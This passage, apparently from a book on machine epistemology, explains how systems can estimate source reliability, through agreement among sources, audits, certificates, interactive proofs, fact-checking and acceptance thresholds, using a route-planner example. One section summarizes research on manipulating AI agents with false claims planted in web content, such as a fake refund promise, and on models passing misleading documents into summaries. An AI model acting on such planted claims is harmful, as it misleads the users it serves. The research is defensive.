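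In 67 days NELL adopted 242,453 beliefs. Human judges checked 100 from each third of the run and found 90 percent correct in the first, 71 percent in the second and 57 percent in the last. Accuracy fell partly because NELL found the easy facts first, and partly because its mistakes led to more mistakes. For example, NELL listed cookies as baked goods and had found the phrase "cookies are enabled in." One component inferred that anything described as "enabled in" something was probably a baked good, and proposed "persistent cookies," which are files that a web browser stores. Another component, which looked at the form of words, had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" named baked goods, so it also classified persistent cookies as baked goods. Both components had learned from the same belief about cookies, so their agreement was weak evidence. This version of NELL also could not drop a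 belief once it had adopted it.

Later versions of NELL could delete beliefs. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that by July 2017 NELL was considering about 117 million beliefs and held 3.8 million of them with high confidence. Its reading had become more accurate over the years, even as people corrected it less often. But it also gave high confidence to some false beliefs. For example, it classified phrases ending in "layer," such as "cloud layer," as positions in sports teams, and it had no easy way to detect this error.

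Mitchell and colleagues also describe methods for estimating the accuracy of NELL's components from how often they agree. If three or more components are better than chance and make independent errors, their agreement rates determine their accuracies exactly. The errors of NELL's components weren't fully independent, so the researchers assumed only that weaker dependence between errors was more likely than stronger dependence. In tests on 15 categories, the estimates differed from the true accuracies by less than one percentage point on average. As of 2018, NELL did not yet use these methods.

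Mitchell and colleagues argue that a learner working alone can check only whether its beliefs are consistent, not whether they are correct. But some kinds of consistency are better evidence than others. A truck's position signal that fits the planner's belief about a bridge supports that belief more than a second reading of the same page does.

In February and March 2019, people on Google Groups' *NELL* forum were asking why the project's server was down.

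### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

Google's researchers applied a similar idea to websites. Knowledge-Based Trust, the system that Dong and colleagues presented in 2015, scored a site by how often its factual claims were correct instead of by how many other sites linked to it. Stripped to its core, the procedure works much like Dawid and Skene's:

1. Assume that every site is right 80 percent of the time.
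2. Use those accuracies to calculate how probable each claim is, given which sites make it.
3. Reset each site's accuracy to the average probability of its claims.
4. Repeat with the new accuracies until they settle.

The assumption of 80 percent also settles the ambiguity of sign, since it takes sites to be better than chance.

Google's system used 16 programs to extract claims from pages, and the programs made far more errors than the pages did. To tell the two kinds of error apart, the system estimated the accuracy of programs and sites separately. Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight pages and five extraction programs. Four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. The programs extract "American" twelve times and "Kenyan" twelve times, so a simple count would be a tie. But five of the twelve Kenyan extractions come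 from pages that give his nationality as American or don't mention it, and the two worst programs produced four of those five.

Dong and colleagues used their trust-scoring method on 2.8 billion extracted claims to score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They then checked 100 high-scoring sites by hand and found 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

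Outside knowledge seemed to help. When the researchers set the starting accuracies using Freebase, a database of facts, the average squared error of the system's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Part of that gain may be circular, since they also used Freebase to decide which claims were true.

The system treated websites as independent. If many sites copy a false claim, step 2 rates the claim as probable, and step 3 then raises the trust score of every site that repeats it. Dong and colleagues knew that some websites copy others and that methods existed to detect copying, but said that using them on billions of sources remained an open problem. Checking every pair among 5.6 million websites would take nearly 16 trillion comparisons.

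*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement to score the documents that a language model reads before answering a question. It represents each document's meaning as a list of numbers and measures the distances between these lists. It then uses the distances among three documents at a time to estimate how far each one is from an imagined true document, much as the formula for three pages estimates accuracy. When the prompt included these scores, the accuracy of the model Mistral 7B on one set of questions rose from 43 to 50 percent, but Gemma 7B's fell from 26.6 to 22.6 percent.

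Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if most of the documents are unreliable. Similarity in meaning is also a poor measure of agreement on a particular fact. Two long pages about a bridge may be nearly identical but disagree about whether it is open.

### Repetition in language models

Language models can mistake repetition for agreement. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. Each pair described an invented person, building or other subject and differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The model had to choose between the two versions, and the researchers measured how much its probabilities changed when they attributed each table to an invented source.

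All 13 models favored a table with a source over one without. Overall, they favored government agencies most, then newspapers, and individual people and social media accounts least. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer was the opposite of the preference the model had shown when choosing between tables in 38 of 195 comparisons.

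The researchers then paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting table from social media, which they presented in three ways.

| How the social media table appeared | Separate accounts | Average shift toward it | Version the models favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice, from the same account | 1 | 30 points | Social media |
| Twice, from two accounts | 2 | 34 points | Social media |
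| Once, with two accounts named above it | 2 | 6 points | Government |

Showing the same account's table twice reversed the ranking in all 13 models, even though the repetition added no evidence. Naming a second account had little effect unless the table appeared again, even though a second account does add evidence if it is independent. The models were mostly responding to the second copy of the text. People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They find a statement more believable if they have heard it before.

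Schuster and colleagues also let the models answer "Can't be answered," which is the right response when two equally plausible tables conflict and neither has a source. Most models rarely chose it. OLMo-2 7B gave it a probability of 0.2 percent, while Qwen2.5 32B, the most cautious, gave it 59 percent. These models are older than the best ones of late 2026, and they had to answer without reasoning first, so newer models may do better.

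Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Retraining worked better. Schuster and colleagues took a small model, Gemma-3-4B, and trained a copy to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. They combined this with an instruction to consider credibility. On kinds of sources left out of the training, the effect of repeating an unsourced table fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model's preference for a government table over an unsourced one fell only from 29.6 points to 21.5.

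A machine could also remove duplicates before the model reads anything. That would have been enough in this experiment, where the copies were identical, but Schuster and colleagues point out that duplicates are harder to match in real documents and that removing them without considering their sources would be a mistake. Two inspectors who examined the same bridge separately may file nearly identical reports, and the second still confirms the first. The route planner should therefore group reports by where their information came from. If thirty pages repeat the county's works schedule and one driver has seen the barrier, the model should receive two reports of the closure, one from the schedule and one from the driver.

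## How a machine can check a claim

A machine that counts how many sources agree, however carefully, still relies on what they report. It can instead verify a claim in several ways. It can observe the fact directly, which requires a sensor in the right place at the right time. It can test a consequence of the claim, which only requires observing something that would probably be different if the claim were false. It can audit a source by choosing a few of its claims at random and observing whether they are true. It can also check a certificate, which is evidence that a calculation can confirm. This requires no observation, but the source has to supply the certificate.

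### Observing the fact or a consequence

A route planner can confirm that a bridge is closed when a truck reaches the barrier, but by then the truck has lost two hours. Checking a camera would be faster, as long as the camera belongs to the planner and the image is recent. An image on someone else's website is just another report from an outside source.

The planner can often test a consequence of a claim instead of the claim itself. If the bridge is closed, drivers have to take the detour, so it should be slow. Suppose the planner's trucks on the detour run late on 90 percent of mornings when the bridge is closed and 10 percent when it is open. If a notice has made the planner 51 percent sure of a closure, late trucks raise that to about 90 percent and punctual ones lower it to about 10 percent. The closure also implies that the county has a road department, but confirming this would not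 help, because the county has one whether or not the bridge is closed.

A machine can test a claim about something it can't observe by checking what else should be true if the claim is correct. A steel bridge built in 1931 should have rivets, because engineers adopted modern high-strength bolts later. A photograph showing only bolts would therefore count against that date, though a bridge from 1921 should have rivets too.

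### Auditing a random sample

A machine that can't check all of a source's claims can check some at random. Suppose a share *f* of the claims are false. A randomly chosen claim is then true with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent choices are all true with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false claim is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the claims are false, checking 59 at random will find at least one false claim with a probability of just over 95 percent, because the chance that all 59 are true is 0.95^59, or about 0.049.

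| Share of claims that are false | Chance that 10 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

How much the machine should trust a source after a clean audit depends on what it believed beforehand. If it starts with the assumption behind Laplace's rule, that every level of reliability is equally likely, 59 clean checks leave it about 95 percent sure that fewer than 5 percent of the source's claims are false. A machine that had reason to be suspicious at the start should be less sure.

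Random audits find common errors but will probably miss a single large lie. If a ferry company posts one false closure among a thousand true reports, 59 random checks will find it about 6 percent of the time. The planner should therefore check every claim that a lot depends on and sample the rest.

The formula also assumes that the source can't predict which claims the machine will check. A source that can predict this will make those claims true and lie elsewhere, and the audit will find nothing even if half the source's claims are false. The planner should save a copy of the page before choosing what to check, so that the source can't correct the page afterward. The planner must also choose the claims using random numbers that the source can't predict, rather than a fixed schedule or a calculation based on the date.

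The machine can also keep a source from predicting the check by mixing questions it knows the answers to with questions it doesn't. Suppose the planner asks a traffic service about 200 past closures, 20 of which its own trucks observed. If the service falsifies one answer in ten and can't tell which 20 the planner knows, it goes undetected with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. With 50 known answers, that falls to half of 1 percent. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea to keep a source honest when it answers questions on a machine's behalf.

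### Claims that come with a certificate

Some claims are hard to discover but easy to check. Suppose a source reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97. A machine looking for those factors by trying each prime number in order would need 23 divisions, but it can check the reported factors with one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as numbers get longer, so a machine can instantly confirm a factorization it could never have found. It doesn't need to know anything about the source, because the multiplication shows whether the claim is true.

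The factors are a certificate, also called a witness. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a fairly short witness that a program can check quickly. *On the Work of Madhu Sudan* gives the example of finding, within a network, a group of a certain size whose members are all linked to each other. The group is the witness. If a consultant claims that one truck can visit forty depots in nine hours, the witness is the route, and a planner can check it by adding up the driving times. The route proves the claim only if those driving times are right.

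Programs can supply witnesses with their answers. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) illustrates this with the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. Suppose a program gives 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, and adds that 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The machine can confirm that 18 divides both numbers. The equation shows that any number dividing both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The checker could still contain a bug, so the framework also includes proving that it is correct.

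*A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) repeats two requirements that earlier work set for certificates. It should be easy to see why a certificate proves the answer, and easy to check that the certificate is valid. Certificates that are easier to check can be harder to produce. For programs that solve logical puzzles, early certificates were very easy to check but much harder to produce, while most modern ones are easy to produce but harder to check.

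A computer-checked proof is also a certificate. Its author writes each step in a formal language, and a program confirms that the step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The check is the same whether the author is a mathematician or a program like AlphaProof. But the checker can't confirm that the theorem means what the reader thinks it means. For example, a consultant could prove that a route is the shortest of those on a list and present it as the shortest of all. The learning machine therefore has to examine the theorem and its assumptions, even if it never reads the proof.

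No such check exists for a claim like "the bridge is closed." A digital signature can show that the road department issued a notice and that nobody altered it, but it can't show that the notice is true.

### Proof by questioning

A certificate that something doesn't exist is often harder to supply. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, like towns joined by roads. Two graphs match, or are isomorphic, if renaming the towns in one can turn it into the other. The right renaming is a certificate that they match. A source could show that they don't match by ruling out every renaming, but there are more than two quintillion of them for just 20 towns.

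An interactive proof avoids this by letting the machine question the source. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. Suppose a source claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic:

1. The machine secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. It renames the towns in the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the source.
3. The source has to say which graph the result came from.
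4. They repeat this with a new toss and a new renaming.

Suppose graph A is a single ring of six towns and graph B is two separate rings of three. Both have six roads, with two at each town, but a source that can tell the graphs apart will always identify which one a shuffled copy came from. If A and B were isomorphic, a shuffled copy would be equally likely to have come from either, and the source could only guess. A source that falsely claims the graphs differ therefore passes each round with probability 1/2. Its chance of passing ten rounds is 1 in 1,024, and its chance of passing twenty is less than one in a million.

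After twenty right answers, the machine can accept that the graphs differ even if it can't tell how. It has to keep the coin toss secret for the same reason an auditor keeps the sample secret. The procedure also works outside mathematics. A mechanic who claims to smell the difference between two brands of diesel can prove it to someone who can't by naming the brand in one unmarked jar after another.

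### Checking a learned model

A source may also offer a machine a prediction rule learned from data. In the lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) imagines a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model that is right 80 percent of the time. A buyer with 400 random examples of its own can check that figure to within about four percentage points. But the buyer can't learn from the figure whether another model of the same kind would be right 95 percent of the time.

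Goldwasser and colleagues, who include Shafer, studied how a machine could check this without learning a model itself. The machine should accept a rule only if

rule's error rate ≤ best error rate in its class + ε

where the class is the set of rules under consideration and ε is a small allowance. An honest source must be able to convince the machine with high probability. A dishonest one, however much computing power it has, must almost never get a worse rule accepted.

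If some rule in the class is guaranteed to be perfect, the machine only has to test the proposed rule on random examples. The number of examples it needs doesn't depend on how complicated the class is. Without that guarantee, the machine also needs evidence that no other rule in the class does much better.

For simple classes of rules, the source can supply that evidence. Suppose each rule predicts that the bridge will close if the wind exceeds some cutoff. The source points out that the bridge closed in winds below 30 mph on 10 percent of nights and stayed open in winds above 40 mph on another 10 percent. A cutoff below 30 mph gives the wrong prediction for every night in the second group, and a cutoff of 30 mph or more gives the wrong prediction for every night in the first. Every cutoff is therefore wrong at least 10 percent of the time, so a rule that is wrong 11 percent of the time is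 nearly the best available. The machine can check the two percentages against a modest random sample of nights, without testing any cutoffs.

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to rules with *d* separate cutoffs. The number of examples needed to learn such a rule grows roughly in proportion to *d*, while the number needed to verify one grows roughly in proportion to √*d*. For 10,000 cutoffs, √*d* is only 100, though the number of examples also depends on the accuracy required. The guarantee is somewhat weaker, because it allows an error rate of up to twice the best one plus ε, but learning to that standard still takes roughly *d* examples.

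The saving comes from checking the source's description of the data instead of building one from scratch. If the source claims that examples fall equally often into 10,000 bins, repeats should begin to appear after roughly 100 draws. If they come much too often, the claim is false, and the machine can detect this long before it has seen every bin. Mutreja and Shafer proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (2022) that verification needs at least about √*d* examples, where *d* now measures the complexity of any class. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class for which verifying takes about as many examples as learning.

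Some rules are hard to learn from random examples alone, so a learner has to ask for the answers in particular cases. A machine checking a claim about such a rule can still rely on random examples, which are easier to collect. Goldwasser and colleagues let the source look up the other answers, while the machine uses hidden questions to catch it if it lies. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, reduced the number of random examples this takes. For a rule that depends on only *k* of its inputs, the number needed is proportional to 2ᵏ, however many irrelevant inputs there are.

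These methods require the source to answer questions from every machine that checks its model. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) replaces these questions with a certificate that the source publishes once. Many learning programs make a long series of queries about the data, choosing each one based on earlier answers. Answering *k* such queries reliably takes a number of examples that grows roughly as √*k*. The certificate lists all the answers, so a machine can check them together, using a number of examples that grows only as log *k*. Going from 100 queries to a million multiplies √*k* by 100 but log *k* by only 3.

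A machine can check the certificate against its own data, even if the source learned from different data. If the planner accepts a delay model from another county, that model is about as good as one the same program could have learned from the planner's own roads. This saves data but not computing time, because the planner still has to follow the program's steps.

Checking can take even less work when the machine has two rival sources. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider a machine that must choose the better of two models with help from two sources, one of which is honest. In the simplest version, the machine sends both sources the same random cases and asks for the correct answers. If the sources disagree, it looks up one disputed answer itself and then trusts the source that was right. A more elaborate version can distinguish models whose error rates are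 very close, and the machine still looks up only one answer. With a single source, it might have to look up almost every answer. However, the sources may need an enormous amount of computing.

The planner could use the simple version with the ferry company and the toll operator. If their histories of the bridge's closures differ, the planner can check a disputed day against its trucks' logs. In practice, though, an honest source can make a mistake, and if the planner checked only the day of that mistake, it would trust the liar. It should therefore check several disputed days. The method also fails if both sources tell the same lie, because the planner will have no disputed days to check.

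### Fact-checking claims about the world

Most claims on the web have no certificate, and the machine often can't observe the facts either. It then has to look for evidence elsewhere. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that AI agents need to do this for their own security, because an attacker can manipulate an agent with false claims instead of instructions. For example, a website might offer airline tickets for £100 and falsely promise to refund 90 percent of the price after three days. A filter that removes instructions from web pages wouldn't catch the false promise.

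Schlichtkrull proposes that agents borrow the procedure of automated fact-checking, which researchers modeled on the work of professional fact-checkers:

1. Choose which claims to check. An agent can skip those that matter little or that it is already sure about, and concentrate on those that could do harm.
2. Gather evidence from outside the document. False claims often recur, so published fact-checks are especially useful. Researchers treat using them as cheating, because a new claim may not have one yet, but an agent has no reason to avoid them.
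3. Criticize the sources by looking for evidence of who runs them and how reliable they have been.
4. Judge whether the claim is true, with a settled policy for cases where evidence is missing or contradictory.

The final step is to explain the decision to users. A standalone machine could instead record its reasons so that it can revise the decision later.

To test the value of such checks, Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 misleading documents and asked whether to include each one in a summary for a user. On average, the models chose to include 89 percent of them, and nearly all of those about fake charities. Adding a sentence that refuted the document cut the average to 39 percent, adding a warning about its source cut it to 15 percent, and adding both cut it to 5 percent.

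These figures measure how well models use a good fact-check, not whether they can produce one, because Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations and warnings. All 60 documents were misleading, so a model that rejected every document that came with a warning would have scored perfectly.

Schlichtkrull cites a 2024 finding that the best systems correctly judged 60 to 65 percent of real-world claims. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, some with images or videos. Half were acceptable as presented, and half were false or misleading. The models could search the web, but only for evidence from before the claim appeared. They rated each claim from −1 to 1. The table gives the share of ratings that fell on the correct side (or in the middle, for uncertain claims) and the average squared error.

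| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search | Squared error with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 91% | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 90% | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77% | 87% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 83% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 77% | 0.35 |

Rating a completely true claim as completely false gives a squared error of 4, so Opus's score is the same as making that mistake once in 22 ratings and getting the rest exactly right. Rothermel and colleagues consider 0.1 acceptable. Stronger models have come out since. Building a specialized fact-checking system around a model didn't necessarily help. With one such system, Loki, Opus's squared error rose to 1.64 because the system labeled so many acceptable claims misleading.

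Without search, the models' average squared error rose from roughly 0.6 to more than 0.8 for claims that appeared after their training data ended. A model may remember published verdicts on older claims, so tests that use old claims can make it look better at checking than it is.

The test also has a different mix of claims from a machine's everyday reading. Half the test's claims are misleading, and the other half are corrected versions that Rothermel and colleagues had language models write, because fact-checkers rarely review claims that turn out to be acceptable. If only 2 percent of the claims a machine reads are false, a fact-checker that is wrong one time in ten will mostly flag true claims, for the same reason that most of the honest dispatcher's reports of closures were false. This is another reason to check selectively.

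When a model has good evidence, it can err on the side of caution. *LiveFact* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 evidence that contradicted each of 1,390 fake claims. The model called 83 percent of the claims fake and only three claims real. *LiveFact* attributes most of the remaining errors to the model being too reluctant to give a verdict. For a standalone machine, withholding a verdict is safer than believing a fake claim, but it leaves the question open.

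### When a source confirms itself

Fact-checking a page against other pages relies on those other pages. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes, Roxanne believes her car's gas gauge but has never found out whether it is accurate. Each day she looks at it and reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full."
2. The tank is full.
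3. So the gauge is right this time.

After many days, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. This is bootstrapping, the same error as scoring a source against beliefs taken from it. Even if the gauge is accurate, she seems to have learned nothing about it.

Vogel used the case against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge is accurate, every step of Roxanne's reasoning is reliable. Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before that person knows the source is reliable. That would include Presumptive Right. But requiring the person to know first that the source is reliable leads to the same trouble as checking Alice's report with Bill and Bill's with Carly.

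Philosophers have offered several replies:

- Some hold that bootstrapping fails only as a way of persuading people. Anyone who doubts the gauge will also doubt Roxanne's premises. But in the story nobody doubts the gauge, and her reasoning still seems worthless.
- Crispin Wright holds that we are entitled to take our basic sources, such as perception, for granted, because otherwise we couldn't inquire into anything. This looks like a practical reason to trust them, not evidence that they are accurate. It also doesn't explain why someone who is entitled to trust a source can't use it to build up its own record.
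- Others follow Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick, who held that you know something only if you wouldn't believe it were it false. Roxanne would believe in her gauge even if it were inaccurate. But this condition also rules out ordinary knowledge. The planner seems to know that a parcel it left in a locked depot is still there, yet it would believe this even if someone had just stolen the parcel.

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* starts from the old idea that an investigation can support a conclusion only if it could also have undermined it. In his example, a king has heard that a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if the rumor is right, and to invent convincing ones if it is wrong. The stories the king hears are all true, but they give him no more reason to believe the rumor than he had before. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation,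 and Roxanne's is another.

Probability theory supports him. Roxanne gets her belief about the fuel from the gauge, so the two will match whether or not the gauge works, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose she measures the fuel with a dipstick instead. The gauge would match the dipstick 95 percent of the time if the gauge works and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. If she starts out 50 percent sure that the gauge works, a match raises her confidence to 83 percent and a mismatch lowers it to 6 percent. Weighted by how likely each result is, these average 50 percent, which is where she started. The weighted average equals the starting confidence in every test, so if no result could lower her confidence, none can raise it.

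A check must therefore be able to come out against the claim, and a favorable result must be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Roxanne would learn nothing by tossing a coin and counting tails against the gauge.

A machine can test a source using the source's own reports. If the gauge rises while Roxanne is driving, something is wrong with it. A steady fall is slight evidence that the gauge works, though one that always reads twice the true level would also fall steadily. The planner can likewise look for contradictions within the road department's site, but this won't reveal an error repeated throughout the site.

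A machine that searches the web to check a web page can easily run a search that seems to confirm the page whether or not it is true. Suppose the planner reads a notice that a bridge is closed, searches for "bridge closed" and counts the pages that agree. If the bridge is closed, the search finds a second page announcing the closure 90 percent of the time. If the notice is false, the search still finds one 85 percent of the time, because other sites copy the notice. Finding a second page therefore favors a closure by only 1.06 to 1. The planner should search for the state of the bridge in neutral words and decide beforehand what result would make it doubt the notice. It should also look for a page that doesn't depend on the notice, such as a bus company's record of this morning's crossings.

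A language model may also compare a page with its own memory, but if the page or a copy of it was in the training text, agreement shows only that the model remembers it. Similarly, a model asked to review its own verdict may repeat its mistake. Titelbaum makes an exception to his rule for people who lose evidence, because someone who forgets a reason for doubt can become more confident without learning anything. The same can happen when a model drops the early part of a long text.

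None of this gives the machine a source it can trust without assuming anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there seems to be no completely satisfactory solution to this problem. The planner can still start with some trust in its position signals, the road department and the bus company, and use each to test the others. Their errors have different causes, so a fault in one will usually make it disagree with the others.

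### Claims that no check can settle

Sutton's verification principle, taken literally, would rule out beliefs about the past and about other minds. No procedure can settle the following kinds of claim either, although a machine can find indirect evidence for many of them:

- what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a truck that took the ferry would have arrived sooner by the bridge;
- a prediction that the machine has to act on before the event;
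- a general claim with no limit in time, such as that no truck will ever damage the bridge, which one case could refute but no number of cases could prove;
- a warning that the machine could test only by causing the harm, such as that a 60-ton truck would bring the bridge down;
- the claim that the machine's senses, memory and reasoning are reliable as a whole, because any test would have to use some of them.

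## Deciding what to accept, doubt or drop

After reading the road department's notice, the route planner is 51 percent sure that the bridge is closed. It may have no way to check, but the trucks still have to leave, so it must plan as if the bridge were closed, plan as if it were open, or find a plan that works tolerably either way. The probability alone isn't enough to choose among these options.

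In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished believing a claim from accepting it. Alston quotes his definitions in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. Believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true when considering it. Accepting a claim means adopting a policy of reasoning and acting from it in a given situation, even if it doesn't feel true. Belief comes in degrees, while acceptance is all or nothing. Cohen asked whether a jury's verdict should state what the jurors believe or what they accept. A juror may feel fairly sure of a defendant's guilt and still vote to acquit because the evidence heard in court doesn't prove it.

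Alston gives the example of a football defensive captain who has to guess the next play. The captain thinks a run up the middle is most likely and lines up the defense for it without feeling sure. In a machine, the probability can replace the feeling of certainty. The planner accepts that the bridge is closed when it starts building routes on that premise.

### What a machine can choose

Descartes held that people decide what to judge true and should hold back when they don't see the matter clearly. Hobbes objected that if something "is reported as credible, we believe it whether we want to or not." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) says that most contemporary authors reject the idea that people can believe something just by deciding to. Alston writes that if he tried to start believing right away that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, he "wouldn't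 know what button to push." People can still influence their beliefs indirectly, for instance by choosing what to read, and they can choose what to accept, within limits. In Alston's example, a team captain predicting the opponents' next play could not accept a prediction that all the evidence ruled out.

A machine that follows Bayes' rule is in the position Hobbes described, because its prior and the likelihood ratio determine the posterior and leave it nothing to decide. It can still choose which page to read next and which claims to use in its plans. But a program that can write to its own memory could, unlike Alston, change a belief at will, for example by replacing 51 percent with 100. It would learn nothing about the bridge by doing so and would spoil every later calculation, so its designer should allow only evidence to change a probability. A language model can't reset its weights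 in the middle of a conversation, but it can write an assumption in its notes and work from it, which is a form of acceptance.

### When a claim is probable enough

Suppose a page reports that a mountain bridge has reopened. If the planner accepts this and it is true, a truck saves an hour compared with the usual road. If it is false, the truck turns back and misses a delivery, which is as bad as losing nine hours. Write *p* for the probability that the report is true, *G* for the gain and *L* for the loss. Accepting the claim then gains, on average,

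*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Staying on the usual road gains nothing, so the planner should act on the claim when this is above zero, which means when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

With a gain of one hour and a loss of nine, the threshold is 0.9. If a false report wasted only one hour, the threshold would be 0.5.

The same figures can be used to work out how much time a check is worth. If the probability that the bridge is open is 0.95, the planner should use it, for an average gain of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5 hours. If the planner could first find out for certain whether the bridge was open, it would use the bridge only when it was, and the average gain would be 0.95 hours. A perfect check is therefore worth making if it takes less than 0.45 hours, or 27 minutes.

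| Probability that the bridge is open | Best choice without a check | Average gain without a check | Average gain with a perfect check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Usual road | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 85% | Usual road | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 90% | Either | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 95% | Bridge | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 99% | Bridge | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

A check is most useful at the threshold where the planner's decision changes, which here is far from the point where the planner is most uncertain. A phone call that delays the truck by ten minutes is worth making when the planner is 95 percent sure, but not at 99 percent.

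Real checks are sometimes wrong. If the planner is 95 percent sure that the bridge is open and a camera shows its true state nine times in ten, the value of checking the camera falls to 0.31 hours. If the camera is right only six times in ten, its value is zero, because even after it shows a closed bridge, the planner would still be 93 percent sure that the bridge was open and would send the truck. A check that can't change the decision isn't worth making for that decision, though the machine may still learn something about the source from it.

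The threshold applies to the claim that the decision depends on, which may combine several others. Suppose a route crosses twenty bridges and the planner is 95 percent sure that each is open. Each claim could pass the threshold separately, but if closures are independent, the chance that all twenty bridges are open is about 36 percent. A machine that accepts claims one by one and then reasons from all of them together can therefore rely on a conclusion that is probably false by its own estimates.

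### Suspending judgment and hedging

The threshold assumes that the machine must accept either the claim or its opposite. Often it can instead suspend judgment and choose a plan that doesn't depend on the answer. The bridge, for example, is 51 percent likely to be closed. A truck sent to it is not delayed if it is open, but is delayed 120 minutes if it is closed. The detour adds 40 minutes in either case. A third road passes within sight of the barrier before the detour begins, so the driver can look and then decide. That route adds 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 50 if it is closed.

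When the probability of a closure is 51 percent, the average is about 61 minutes for the bridge, 40 for the detour and 30 for the third road. The third road is the best choice whenever that probability is between 12.5 and 75 percent. Below that range the planner should accept that the bridge is open, and above it that the bridge is closed. Without the third road, the planner would switch from the bridge to the detour at 33 percent.

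Sending half of the trucks each way is a poorer hedge. It averages about 51 minutes per truck, midway between the two plans, so it makes sense only if delaying the whole fleet would be much worse than delaying half of it, or if the first truck to arrive can warn the others.

When the possible loss is enormous, the planner may be unable to justify accepting a claim. If a bridge collapse is 10,000 times as bad as the detour the planner hopes to avoid, the planner would need to be more than 99.99 percent sure that the bridge can carry the truck. Hardly any source is reliable enough to justify that confidence on its own. The planner can take the detour without resolving the engineers' disagreement.

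### Whether stakes should affect belief

An obvious objection is that the truck's cargo has nothing to do with whether a bridge is open, so the consequences of a mistake shouldn't affect what anyone believes about the bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* associates this kind of view with W. K. Clifford. Strict evidentialists hold, roughly, that people should form beliefs only on sufficient evidence.

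The reply is that stakes affect only acceptance, not belief. Suppose two planners read the same page, and each becomes 93 percent sure that a bridge is open. One is moving gravel and needs to be 80 percent sure to accept the claim. The other is moving a donor kidney and needs to be 99 percent sure. Only the first accepts the claim, though both have the same belief about the bridge. People also act as if something were true, or refuse to, because a lot is at stake.

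The reply seems right, but stakes still affect belief indirectly. The planner with the kidney has more reason to telephone the road department, and the call may change the planner's probability. An evidentialist can allow this, since the change comes from evidence. A second principle found in Clifford, that it is always wrong to ignore relevant evidence, is harder to satisfy. A machine that takes in more claims than it can check has to ignore some relevant evidence, and it can use the value of each check to decide what to ignore with the least harm.

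A machine can also confuse the two attitudes by storing them badly. If the gravel planner writes "the bridge is open" in a shared database, the kidney planner may treat the claim as settled. The entry should include the 93 percent and the gravel planner's purpose in accepting the claim.

### Revising what the machine has accepted

Practical systems reason from a set of accepted claims. A machine could in principle accept none and instead keep a probability for every combination of claims, but even thirty yes-or-no claims have over a billion combinations. A system that accepts claims needs a way to revise the set when a new report contradicts it.

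The standard theory dates from 1985 and is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets it out. A belief set contains every sentence that the machine is committed to, including everything that follows logically from the others. It can change in three ways:

- Expansion adds a sentence and its consequences and removes nothing.
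- Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that it no longer follows from what remains.
- Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever is necessary to keep the set consistent.

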